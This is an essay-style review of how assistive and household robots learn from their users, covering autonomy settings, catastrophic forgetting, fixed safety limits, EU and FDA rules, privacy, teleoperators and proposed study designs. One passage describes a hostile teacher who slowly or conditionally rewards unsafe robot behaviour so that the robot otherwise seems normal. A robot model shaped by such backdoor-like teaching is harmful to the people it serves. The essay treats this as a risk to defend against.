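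People also do some teaching without being prompted by the robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-day study in the home of a man who controlled a mobile robot with electrical signals from his forearm muscles. An optional aid could line the robot up with an object he named, but it sometimes picked the wrong one. He learned to place things where its camera could see them and to say "energy drink" instead of "can". The aid then worked better only because he had adapted to it.

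The burden can also fall on other people. The man who ate with the feeding robot at home expected that his caregivers would rather feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable.

### Who sets the dial?

Adjustable autonomy seems to avoid this trade-off, because each person can choose how much the robot does. It worked well for the man with the feeding robot. He could let it act, pause it and choose the next step, or control the arm directly. When glare interfered with its face detection, he didn't want the fork approaching his eyes automatically. He found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he could make the final movement himself with one button.

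He liked adjusting the arm's positions, but when the researchers showed him how the robot represented nearby obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that".

In the 12-day study, the man with the muscle sensors could adjust the robot's autonomy without a separate setting. When the robot drove between rooms, it followed its planned route only while he signalled "forward", and if he steered the other way, it followed his command instead. The times he took to fetch and drink from a cup were 2.3 times as spread out without the alignment aid as with it. Some of the extra spread may reflect practice, because he had been improving all week and got the aid only on the ninth day.

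The two home studies each followed one man, as did the seven-day study in *Independence in the Home* (2023) and the repeated week-long deployments in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024). These studies show that adjustable autonomy can work in a real home with researchers nearby, but not how many people would want it or keep using it.

Larger experiments suggest that many people leave the autonomy setting largely unchanged. In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for $\alpha$, which started at 0.5 each time. In 54% of the 192 attempts, the average setting stayed at or near 0.5. It was around full autonomy in 20% and at fully manual control in 5%. Only 16% of attempts included a change large enough for people to notice. They suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial took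 too much mental effort. The default may therefore determine the level of autonomy for most users.

When people tune the robot themselves, they may not choose what its designers would. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customise how a robotic arm shared control with them. All of them settled on an arrangement. According to Collier and colleagues, these arrangements weren't the best by standard performance measures, even though the users had tried one that was. A designer could treat this as a mistake to correct or as evidence that the measures leave out something users care about.

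The robot can also set its own level of autonomy. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) studied 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, to look for signs in their performance that autonomy should switch on. Many other systems take over more as they become more confident about the person's goal. The person doesn't have to use a dial, but a robot that is confident about the wrong goal will take the most control just when the person needs it back. An override that always takes priority, like the one for driving between rooms, limits the damage.

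Adjustable autonomy settles part of the dispute because people who want a chore done and people who want to steer can use the same robot. It doesn't settle who chooses the default level of autonomy, when the robot may change it, or whether the robot learns from people's choices. If it doesn't learn, a person could lower the setting every evening for a year and still find it back at 0.5 the next morning.

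It is also unclear whose control should count. In one scenario in Yang and colleagues' survey, a robot would play board games with the participant's ill mother while the participant was away. Participants most often wanted to control the robot themselves, and some thought a human operator would make the mother less lonely, but the survey did not collect any mothers' views.

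## Whether a robot that keeps learning can stay safe and accountable

If a robot remembered how much autonomy its owner wanted, the owner wouldn't have to reset it every morning, but the robot would no longer behave exactly as it did when its maker tested it. The strongest objection to learning in use is that a robot may behave differently within days of inspectors approving it.

Fixing a robot's weights before delivery avoids only part of the problem, because the company can still update the robot's software. But the company chooses when to send an update and can test it first. If a robot learns directly from a family, a push on its arm may change its behavior without anyone at the company seeing it.

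### How a lesson about a pan can break a glass

A neural network's skills share many of the same weights, so training on one skill can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An invented example with only two weights shows how it happens. Suppose a robot sets its grip force $f$, in newtons, from an object's mass $m$, in kilograms:

$$f = w_0 + w_1 m, \qquad w_0 = 5,\; w_1 = 10.$$

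A heavy pan slips, and the owner teaches the robot to hold it with 30 newtons of force instead of 20. Ordinary training adjusts both model weights until the robot holds the pan with the new force, ending at about 8.1 and 14.6.

| Object | Grip before the lesson | After training on the pan | After training on the pan and the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass (0.2 kg) | 7 N | 11 N | 7 N |
| Jug (0.8 kg) | 13 N | 19.8 N | 17.6 N |
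| Pan (1.5 kg) | 20 N | 30 N | 30 N |

After training on the pan alone, the robot squeezes the glass more than 50% harder. A common remedy is to mix examples of old skills into the new training, as in the last column. That protects the glass, but the grip on the jug still tightens by about a third. The developer also has to keep old recordings, which is awkward if they come from people's homes.

A VLA has far more weights, so its lessons need not interfere with each other this directly. But in the phone-charging experiment, imitating the operator's corrections still made a real VLA worse at the task the operator was correcting.

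### From one household to a fleet

Karcini and colleagues propose that robots at work send people's corrections back into training. A whole fleet could then learn from one robot's mistake, but a bad correction from one household could also affect the robots in every other home.

A large fleet doesn't necessarily dilute such a lesson. Suppose 100,000 homes have the same robot and only 20 have a stairlift. If 19 of those households correct the robot near the stairlift once each and the other corrects it 80 times, that one household supplies 81% of the corrections about stairlifts. Counting each household equally would reduce its share to 5%.

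A correction that is right in one home can also be wrong in another. "Don't squeeze the glass" applies in every kitchen, but "put it on the lower shelf" applies only in some. A company that pools corrections has to tell these two kinds apart, and a push on the robot's arm doesn't show which kind it is.

A careless teacher might teach a robot unsafe behaviour by accident. If a child cheers when the robot throws a toy into the basket, the robot might learn to throw things. A hostile teacher is harder to catch, because they can reward unsafe behaviour gradually or only in a rare situation, so that the robot otherwise seems normal. Limiting who can teach the robot and reviewing lessons before they reach other homes would reduce both risks. Neither measure helps much if the hostile person lives in the house and has permission to teach.

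### Limits that learning can't move

The most direct safeguard is a fixed layer between the learned policy and the motors, like the reflex layer in Dey's design. The layer checks each movement the policy outputs against limits on speed, force and position, and sends the motors only movements within those limits.

For example, an arm moving at speed $v$ travels a distance

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

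before it stops, where $t_r$ is its reaction time and $b$ its braking rate. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 20 cm. If someone's hand is 10 cm away, the layer has to hold the arm below about 0.6 metres per second. Nothing that the family teaches the policy can change this calculation.

The support for this safeguard is mostly engineering logic, which is strong for hazards the layer can measure. But the safeguard doesn't help if the robot gently hands someone the wrong medicine. It also depends on knowing where the hand is. If a learned vision system supplies that information and keeps learning, the limit is no longer really fixed.

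Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person it stopped to avoid, so its safe response may be to keep balancing with its arms still.

### Keeping what a family teaches separate

Developers can also leave the main policy unchanged and store what each household teaches in a small, separate component. The robot then acts on $\pi(a \mid o;\, \theta_0, \phi)$, where $\theta_0$ is the tested set of weights that every robot shares and $\phi$ holds one household's lessons. This component could be a few extra weights, a list of preferences or a short program. A bad lesson affects only that household's robot, and deleting $\phi$ restores the shared policy.

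HAND's small weight adjustments and Bahety and colleagues' correction programs are decent evidence that a small component can hold useful lessons. But those experiments mainly tested how well robots learn, so they are weaker evidence that the approach keeps robots safe.

A small component can still have large effects. One stored number that sets the robot's speed would change every movement it makes. Designers therefore need to restrict what $\phi$ can do as well as how big it is. For instance, they could let a family slow the robot down but never speed it up beyond the maximum the company tested.

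This arrangement gives up some of the benefit of a fleet. If the robots never share what they learn in each home, 100,000 families may each have to teach their robot not to crush a paper cup.

### Testing Friday's robot

Before releasing an update, a company can test the new version on the old tasks. This catches large failures, such as the drop from 90% to 63% in phone charging, which showed up in 60 trials.

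Small losses are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85%, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a company would need nearly 700 trials of each version. Testing a single update on 20 chores would take over 27,000 trials. Ruling out rare dangers also takes many trials. If a robot completes 3,000 trials without an accident, its true accident rate could still be about one in 1,000. Simulation is cheaper, but it can miss problems that involve anything the simulator models incorrectly.

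Undetected losses can also add up. If each weekly update lowered a robot's success rate on a chore by 1% of its current value, the rate would fall from 90% to about 53% in a year, though no single week's drop would look alarming. Companies should therefore compare each new version with the one that inspectors approved as well as with last week's.

### Going back

If a bad update gets through, the company can restore an earlier version. Because weights are stored numbers, this brings back the old policy exactly, provided the company kept a copy and the rest of the software still works with it. Restoring an earlier version is therefore the easiest safeguard to justify technically, but it works only after someone has noticed the problem.

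Suppose an update causes one accident in 10,000 days of use, and the company takes a week to notice and respond. Sending the update to 100,000 robots at once would cause about 70 accidents in that week, compared with an expected 0.7 if the company started with 1,000 robots. The smaller release might not reveal the fault within a week, so the company would have to wait longer before expanding it.

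Restoring a robot's earlier weights doesn't repair a broken glass or undo what people have learned. Someone who has got used to the robot's newer behavior may reach for the cup in the wrong place after the older version is restored. The company should tell them about the change, even if it makes the robot safer.

### What European law requires of a machine that learns

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It has specific rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy.

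Under the regulation, manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including changes during a "learning phase". In principle, this covers an authorised but hostile teacher. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, but the machine does not have to learn from the correction.

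The machine may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This rule is easy to apply to a robot that loads one conveyor belt, but much harder to apply to one sold for its ability to do chores that nobody specified in advance.

The European Union's law deals with robots that change after sale mainly by relying on the manufacturer to foresee the changes. In its preamble, the EU explains that the risk assessment should include software updates and changes in behaviour that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. A change that the manufacturer didn't foresee, and that makes the machine dangerous enough to need significant new protection, counts as a "substantial modification" and generally requires a new assessment. So a robot may keep learning without a new assessment each time, as long as it stays within what its manufacturer planned for.

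According to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, third-party assessment is compulsory for self-evolving components that ensure safety functions. A learned policy therefore doesn't automatically need this assessment, and a manufacturer can avoid it by keeping learning out of the safety layer. That is a useful incentive to build the fixed limits described above. The Machinery Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a robot that changes only when its company retrains it and sends out new weights.

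The regulation also requires that a machine be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and that it collect evidence of changes to its software. Logs of safety-software versions must cover five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems one year. But those logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. This provision doesn't give an injured resident the right to see them.

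These rules may not apply to a home robot at all. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, as a washing machine with Wi-Fi does. It isn't obvious whether a humanoid that folds towels counts as a household appliance.

### Where the AI Act comes in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used for safety in products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products those requirements cover directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

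Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, calls this a "two-year limbo". Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. The worry about missing safeguards is reasonable, but moving machinery out of the Act isn't the main cause of the delay, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. Machinery will have weaker safeguards than those products only if the Commission's new requirements are late or weaker. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning and logs will apply.

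Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards during the transition. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard, on quality management, had been published, in October 2026, and that the rest were still in development.

Because of the exclusion for household appliances, a home robot might count as a connected appliance rather than as machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the high-risk rules still apply directly to radio equipment, so such a robot could be directly subject to the AI Act from August 2028 if its AI met the test for high risk.

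### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more explicit procedure, though only for medical devices. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends how a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI-enabled device in a plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

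A plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier version, explains in more detail. For a powered ankle, the description of modifications might be that the software will adjust stiffness to each wearer within a stated range. The modification protocol would cover how the company collects data, retrains and tests the software, and delivers the update. The impact assessment would weigh benefits such as more comfort on grass against risks such as a greater chance of stumbling.

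Plans can allow personal learning. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same for every device or vary by clinic or patient. The label should warn users that the device's performance may change.

The guidance isn't binding, but plans have a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA describes in its slides as already in effect.

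This is a good answer to the Monday-and-Friday objection, because regulators approve a range of behaviour and a way of checking it instead of one frozen version. It still depends on tests sensitive enough to detect a decline. Such a plan would also be hard to write for a general household robot, because what it will learn is much less predictable than an ankle's stiffness. A robot that only folds towels isn't a medical device, so the FDA's procedure wouldn't cover it.

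### Who is in the picture?

All these safeguards are about what the robot does. Learning in use also affects the people whose homes and work supply the data.

A robot has to see a home to work in it. If a robot running a model like π0 takes three pictures for every second of movement, it takes 86,400 in an eight-hour day. It may process them on board and delete them, but a company that wants to learn from failures has a reason to keep the pictures taken when something went wrong. In a home, those could show a resident who fell, a family argument or an open medicine drawer.

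In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) warn that a humanoid's gaze, tone and gestures can win people's trust before it has proved reliable. Someone may become attached to a robot that appears to care about them while a distant manufacturer or service provider controls its objectives and their data. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it gives designers a reason to make it obvious when the robot is recording, for example with a light that people can't mistake for part of its face.

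The owner can't consent for everyone in the room. The Omnibus sets a demanding standard of consent for a different problem, AI-generated intimate images. It requires "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent from the person depicted. If the same standard applied to home robots, guests and carers would need a way to refuse. Agreeing to let the robot see the kitchen wouldn't count as consent for a stranger to watch or a company to train on the video. And if the robot stopped working when its owner refused to share training data, the owner would be under pressure to agree, so their consent would hardly be free.

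Withdrawing consent is harder still, because the weights trained on a video remain after the company deletes it. Going back to an earlier version of the model could also restore a lesson that someone had asked the company to remove. Retraining on old recordings to counter catastrophic forgetting makes this worse, because it gives the company a reason to keep them. Storing what a robot learns from a family in a separate personal component helps, because the family can delete it without affecting anyone else's robot.

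### The operator behind the robot

Sometimes a person is watching through the robot's cameras. In *Building the Human Layer*, the blogger alexandraoxenoid claims that robot companies increasingly rely on remote operators and sometimes don't mention them. She contrasts this with a café in Tokyo where people with severe disabilities work from home by operating robots, and customers know who they are talking to. She names no robot company and gives no evidence that hiding operators is common, and at least one company, 1X, is open about its remote experts.

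Her distinction is still useful. A resident who doesn't know that a person is operating the robot may undress in front of it and overestimate what it can do by itself. The AI Act doesn't clearly solve this. According to Mondaq, its duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI has applied to newly marketed systems since 2 August 2026. But a hidden operator creates the opposite problem, because people think they are dealing only with a machine.

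A fair arrangement would let residents approve each session, see when it starts and ends, and keep certain rooms off limits. They should also be able to stop the robot, no matter who is driving it. The Machinery Regulation supports this for the machines it covers. When a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for their stop controls. The regulation also requires that a lost wireless connection not create a hazard.

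Operators need protection too. If a glass breaks, a record of who or what was in control would show whether to look for the cause in the operator's command, the policy or a delay in the connection. Without that record, the operator is the easiest person to blame. Operators may also see distressing things in other people's homes, so they need a way to end a session without losing pay.

Operators who correct a robot may be helping to make their own jobs unnecessary. An hourly wage pays an operator for helping the robot today, but the company may use the same correction in every later version. Operators could reasonably ask for separate payment when their work becomes training data.

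### Paid by the video

The same question arises for people who record their chores for money. Леви reports, citing the company, that Figure's programme has over 86,000 active participants a week and takes in about 35 minutes of video a second. That averages about four hours per person per week, so for many of them it may be closer to a part-time job than an occasional favour.

Figure paid an average of slightly less than a dollar per video. Whether that is good pay depends on how long a video takes to record, including preparation and any rejected attempts. A fair rate would cover all of that time, and it might not cost much per robot. Figure had paid out $15 million when it announced the dataset, which comes to $150 per robot if spread over 100,000 robots. Doubling the pay would add another $150 per robot.

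Paying someone to record video doesn't secure the consent of anyone else who appears in it. Someone who films themselves serving café guests also films the guests, and a participant who records chores in a shared flat may film an unpaid flatmate. Blurring faces helps, but a room, a voice or a pile of letters can still identify someone.

Participants also have a stake in how the robots are later used. Someone who stocks shelves for a living may be happy to help build a robot for disabled people at home, but not one that replaces their colleagues. A company could let participants choose among broad uses before it trains the model, honour withdrawals from the next training run onward, and negotiate changes of use with representatives they elect. Letting each participant veto individual products would be unworkable once their videos are mixed into one model.

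## What researchers propose to build and measure

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much robots learn from human teachers, so it is hard to tell whether paying those teachers is worthwhile. Baraka and colleagues note that human-interactive robot learning (HIRL) lacks standard metrics and benchmarks. Some studies test a learning method with untrained volunteers, others with experts, and others with a simulated teacher that never makes a mistake, so their results are hard to compare.

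### What HIRL researchers want to find out

Baraka and colleagues list 16 open problems, four each on the human teacher, the robot's learning, the interaction between them and the wider context.

Researchers ask who should teach the robot and when. A household robot might do best to ask the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car. They also want to measure how easily a teacher can switch between methods, for example from demonstrating a task to explaining it.

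A lesson can go badly because the person taught it poorly or because the robot misunderstands what the person wants. These problems need different remedies, and the robot often can't tell which has happened. Researchers also need to estimate what a robot could still learn. A robot that folds 60% of towels correctly after a month might be halfway to mastering the job or might never get any better.

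Studies of how people and robots interact are hard to repeat. A recording of someone teaching one robot is of limited use for training another, because the second robot would make different mistakes and the person would react differently to them. Baraka and colleagues still want researchers to share such recordings, which can show how teacher and learner affect each other.

One wider problem is who is accountable for what a robot learns. Baraka and colleagues compare the robot's design to an online platform and its lessons to the content people post. A designer could block some lessons outright, such as how to use a weapon, but others would need human judgement.

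Researchers recommend that their field stop treating people as perfect sources of answers and get by with less data, computing power and human effort. They also recommend letting people and robots trade the roles of teacher and learner, and taking misuse seriously. In 2016, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up hateful language from Twitter users within 16 hours.

The call to use less computing power rests partly on the claim that robots can't count on an internet connection and so must learn on their own hardware. This argument is weak for homes with good broadband. Privacy is a better reason, since what a family teaches its robot could then stay in the house.

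### Where people come on other agendas

VLA developers have different priorities. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) lists coordination with people tenth, after problems such as reasoning, training data and safety. The order may not be a ranking, but the list's content also gives little attention to people. The discussion of evaluation calls for more varied robots, surroundings and senses, but not for measuring how the people around the robot fare. It treats differences between the people who record training data as noise, whereas HIRL researchers want robots to adapt to such differences.

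Poria and colleagues say that explicit communication with today's VLAs runs one way, from person to robot. Hi Robot, which can reply to its user, is a partial exception. They suggest that robots should explain their reasoning and ask for missing information. As support, they cite models that produce a picture of the intended result, or a written rationale, before acting. This step improved the robots' performance, but that doesn't show that people understood the robots any better.

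Dey, who wants wearable robots and their wearers to adapt to each other, asks for benchmarks that include uneven outdoor ground, growing fatigue and prolonged use. These could show whether a powered leg that works well for ten minutes in a laboratory still works well at the end of a long walk. She also wants clinicians, physical therapists and users to help choose the goals, such as fewer falls, less effort and more comfort.

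Her call for open data is harder to reconcile with her concern for privacy. Recordings of someone's muscles and gait are sensitive. She suggests protecting them by processing data on the device or by federated learning, in which devices help train a shared model without sharing their raw data. Neither method produces a public dataset, so researchers would still need volunteers who agree to publish their recordings.

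### A robot that reaches the target but doesn't stop

In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) propose judging humanoid robots on physical, cognitive, social and ethical aspects. The name adapts "human factors", the study of how to design tools and workplaces around people's abilities. The researchers argue that a robot should move in ways that people nearby can predict, and they tested whether one humanoid's arm follows a well-known pattern in human movement.

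Fitts' law describes how long people take to reach a target of width $W$ at distance $D$:

$$\text{time} = a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the task. Doubling the distance, or halving the target's width, adds $b$ seconds.

An operator guided the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid by hand 99 times, moving a pencil tip to a 2 cm square from 20, 30, 40 or 50 cm away. The researchers then trained a small network to imitate these movements. Fitts' law explained 74% of the variation in the operator's times and 60% of the variation in the network's times in simulation. On the real robot, the network's times no longer followed the law. Making the arm stiffer raised the success rate but didn't change this.

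The robot often arrived at the square and then circled it instead of stopping. A test that counted only arrivals would have missed this failure, which would matter to someone waiting to take a cup from the robot. Liu and colleagues suspect the training method, which penalised the squared error. An error a tenth as large then counts only a hundredth as much, so learning the last part of the movement reduced the penalty very little.

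The experiment gives a good reason to check how a robot stops, but it is weak evidence that robots should obey Fitts' law. The robot ran without feedback from its sensors, which would make almost any arm drift. All the targets were the same width, so the results can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of distance. No observers reported whether the movements were hard to predict. Liu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim that robots should copy people in every respect.

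### Choosing an object by looking at it

Other researchers are building better ways for people to tell a robot what they want. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets people pick out an object by looking at it, which helps when "that bun" could mean any of four buns on the table.

The user wears glasses that track their eyes and says a keyword. Software finds the object they are looking at in the glasses' picture, then divides the robot's own picture into candidate objects. It chooses the candidate $k$ that looks most similar:

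$$k^* = \arg\max_k \cos(f_{\text{gaze}}, f_k),$$

where each $f$ is a list of numbers that summarises an object's appearance. The software outlines the chosen object in the image that the VLA receives, and also passes the object's position and appearance to the part of the VLA that generates movements. It tracks the object until the next keyword, so the user doesn't have to keep staring.

Over 15 tasks with 50 trials each, a G1 humanoid using the gaze system succeeded 83.5% of the time. The best of three alternatives, which used the same base model and detailed verbal descriptions, succeeded 41.5% of the time. When the user switched to a different object partway through, the gaze system succeeded in only 14 of 30 trials, and the best alternative in five.

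This is strong evidence that gaze can specify an object better than words. Zuo and colleagues didn't compare gaze with tapping the object on a screen, which might work just as well without the risk that the robot mistakes an idle glance for a request.

The robot also learns nothing from the user's gaze, so the user has to pick out the same cup again tomorrow. Baraka and colleagues imagine a car that does learn from its driver's gaze. If the driver usually looks at a pedestrian before braking, the car learns to get ready to slow down when the driver looks at one.

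### Preferences that the user can read

If a robot does learn what someone wants, that person should be able to check what it has learned. Chen, Shah and Bobu, in *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, store each preference as a readable rule with three parts:

$$b = (\phi(s),\, h,\, d).$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is some attribute of the situation $s$, $h$ is a threshold, and $d$ is the side of the threshold that the person accepts. For a car, the attribute might be how aggressively it drives. Someone who tolerates more aggression in the city than in the suburbs needs a different threshold in each place, but the robot doesn't have to learn a new idea of aggression.

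After a correction, a vision-language model proposes five preferences that might explain it, and the person picks the closest. If someone moves a red book next to other red books, the model might suggest that they sort by author, title or colour. The table compares this method with giving the same model the same number of corrections without the chosen preferences.

| Task and hidden preference | Corrections | Accuracy with readable rules | Accuracy without them |
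|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving books by colour | 1 | 75% | 20% |
| Treating decorated clothes as delicate | Up to 4 | 75% | 56% |
| Matching stationery by theme | Up to 2 | 67% | 37% |

The gain was largest for the bookshelf, where what the person wanted differed most from common practice. On its own, the model tended to alphabetise the books even when this contradicted the correction.

These results are preliminary. Chen and colleagues ran each test five times, and the language model GPT-4o made the decisions in place of a robot's policy. The person's choice from five options also gave the model information it didn't get in the comparison, so the readable format may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test, the model wrote a formula that correctly scored a red book among blue ones as worse than a red book among red ones. But it couldn't write one that marked the boundary between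 acceptable and unacceptable, and a robot would need to know that boundary before it acted.

### Tests of how well robots work with people

In PARTNR, a benchmark from Meta, a person and a robot share household chores in a simulated home. This is closer to family life than having a robot work alone, because the two have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. But a pair can do this well without learning anything from each other. To measure learning, researchers would have to test the same pair again and see whether they had improved.

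*HRIBench* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a vision-language model's more basic ability to understand the people it sees. Its 1,000 questions cover gestures, ambiguous requests, the positions of people and objects, polite routes through a crowd, and people's identities. In some scenes, a person gestures to someone outside the camera's view, and the model has to work out that the gesture isn't meant for the robot.

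The best of 11 models averaged 50% on four of the five subjects, while human experts scored at least 90% on each. It took about 42 seconds per question. Shi and colleagues cite research that a pause of more than 0.7 seconds disrupts a conversation. Only two models answered within that time, and both scored below chance. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Accuracy and speed are still worth measuring together, because a robot that takes 40 seconds to understand a raised hand may understand it too late to avoid a collision.

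### Why success rate isn't enough

If a robot's success rate rises from 60% to 90% during its first two months in a home, the robot may have learned from the family. The family may also have learned to put things where the robot can find them, or stopped asking for the chores it always gets wrong. People using Koczy and colleagues' robotic hand became 23% faster even though the robot's policy stayed the same. Five further measures would help distinguish changes in the robot from changes in the people using it.

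Human effort is the time people spend teaching, supervising, preparing the room and cleaning up after failures, divided by the number of chores the robot finishes. An owner who spends 90 minutes a week on a robot that finishes 15 chores spends six minutes per chore. If each chore takes five minutes by hand, the robot takes more of the owner's time than it saves. Minutes don't capture mental strain, so Liu and colleagues recommend adding NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

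The correction rate is the share of a robot's attempts that a person corrects each week. Researchers can't interpret it without also checking the attempts that nobody corrected. If a robot makes mistakes on 20% of attempts and its owner corrects 90% of them, the correction rate is 18%. It falls to 9% if the robot makes half as many mistakes and the owner still corrects 90% of them, but also if the robot makes as many as before and the owner corrects only 45%. Reviewing a random sample of recordings with the owner would show which had happened.

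To measure fit to a changing preference, researchers could ask people each week, away from the robot, to choose among pictures of the finished job. Fit is the share of chores that the robot did the way the person currently prefers. Researchers should also count how many chores the robot takes to adapt after a change. They should keep the person's original answers too, because fit can rise when the person's preference changes and the robot's behavior doesn't. If a family wanted its glasses on the lower shelf in week one and on the upper shelf in week eight, a robot that always used the upper shelf would go from no fit to a perfect fit without learning anything.

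Researchers can measure a person's sense of control by asking how much they agree with statements such as "I can get the robot to do this my way". Liu and colleagues warn that people may report high trust in a robot yet hesitate around it or avoid it. Adding a practical test would therefore help, such as timing how long someone takes to stop the robot or make it do a chore differently.

Performance after a change of partner is how well a person does with someone else's robot, compared with their own. A large drop means that much of what a pair learned was specific to that pair.

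### One study that could separate the positions

Researchers could use all five measures in a single experiment with 100 households. Half would first practise for two weeks with a robot that doesn't learn, while the other half would start with no experience. Researchers would then reset every robot and randomly give each household either a frozen or an adapting one for eight weeks, with 25 households in each of the four combinations. The trial needs to be long because, as Liu and colleagues note, novelty can make a robot seem better than it is.

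Both kinds of robot would start with the same weights, obey commands and accept corrections during a chore. The frozen robot would discard each correction when the chore ended, while the adapting robot would keep it and also maintain an estimate of how each user's habits and wishes were changing. Without that estimate, a disappointing result would be evidence against learning from corrections but not against Dey's proposal. Participants would have to agree in advance that their teaching might have no effect.

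The chores should include some with a right answer, like folding a towel corner to corner, and some that depend on taste, like putting away the glasses. In week five, researchers would give each household a reason to change its preferences, such as a new set of shelves.

In the final week, everyone would work in a test kitchen with three robots in random order: their own, a stranger's from the same group, and one with factory settings. The table uses invented results for the adapting robots to show how researchers could divide up the improvement on chores with a right answer.

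| Pair | Success | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| New user, factory settings | 50% | Starting point |
| Experienced user, factory settings | 62% | 12 points from the user's learning |
| Experienced user, a stranger's adapted robot | 77% | 15 points from robot learning that works for other people |
| Experienced user, their own adapted robot | 85% | 8 points from what the two learned about each other |

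The frozen robots all have the same weights, so swapping them shouldn't matter. If people still did worse with a stranger's frozen robot, the cause would be something like a worn motor, and researchers could allow for this when interpreting the other swaps.

### What each position predicts

| Comparison | Train first | People as continuing teachers | Two adapting partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting against frozen robots after eight weeks | About equal success, with less effort for owners of frozen robots | Adapting robots do better, mostly on matters of taste | Adapting robots do better on both kinds of chore |
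| Practice before the study | Helps at first, then new users catch up | Helps users give better corrections | Helps at first, but may get in the way once the robot changes |
| After the change of shelves | A new instruction is enough | A few corrections are enough, and the robot remembers them | The robot notices the change with little prompting |
| Working with a stranger's adapted robot | Little change | Little change on towels, a large drop on glasses | A large drop on both |

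The towel results matter most in the last row. Any robot that has learned one family's preferences will put another family's glasses in the wrong place, so a drop on glasses wouldn't distinguish teaching from mutual adaptation. A large drop on towels would mean that the person and the robot had come to depend on each other's ways of working.

Owners' sense of control could also decide between positions that are tied on success. If owners of adapting robots felt no more in control than other owners, despite their corrections, one of the main reasons for continued teaching would be gone.

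Advocates of training first could object that the comparison is unfair because the adapting robots get many hours of human teaching that the frozen ones don't. Adding a third group of robots would address this objection. Their developers would spend the same number of hours recording new training data elsewhere, then send every robot in the group the same update halfway through.

### What cost and dropout would do

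At an assumed price of $20,000 each, 100 robots would cost $2 million. Two hours of technical support per household per week would add 1,600 hours of work. Researchers could instead buy 25 robots and run the study in four 11-week rounds, but that would take about ten months. All the robots would have to use the same base model throughout, so by the end the study might be testing a model that is no longer sold.

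A smaller study would be cheaper but could easily miss the effect that matters most to the third position. Suppose people do 8 points better on average with their own adapted robot than with a stranger's, and this difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across people. Researchers would then need about 49 users of adapting robots for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the design has 50. If 30% of those users dropped out, the chance would fall to about 66%. To finish with 100 households at that dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 143.

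Dropout can bias the results, and recruiting more people doesn't fix this. Suppose 30 of the 50 households with frozen robots get 80% success and the other 20 get 40%, an average of 64%. If half of those 20 drop out, the average among the remaining households rises to 70%, although no robot has improved. Dropout could also make the adapting robots look better than they are, if the people who found teaching exhausting left first. Researchers should therefore report dropout as a result in itself, ask people why they left, and invite them to the final tests anyway.

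Wearable devices might be easier to start with. A powered leg gets far more practice with its user in a week than a towel-folding robot does, and the clinical partners Dey wants could recruit wearers and keep in touch with them. Researchers could also swap learned settings between wearers' legs, within safe limits, without moving any hardware. The results would show whether wearer and leg adapt to each other, but they wouldn't determine how much a family should have to teach a kitchen robot.
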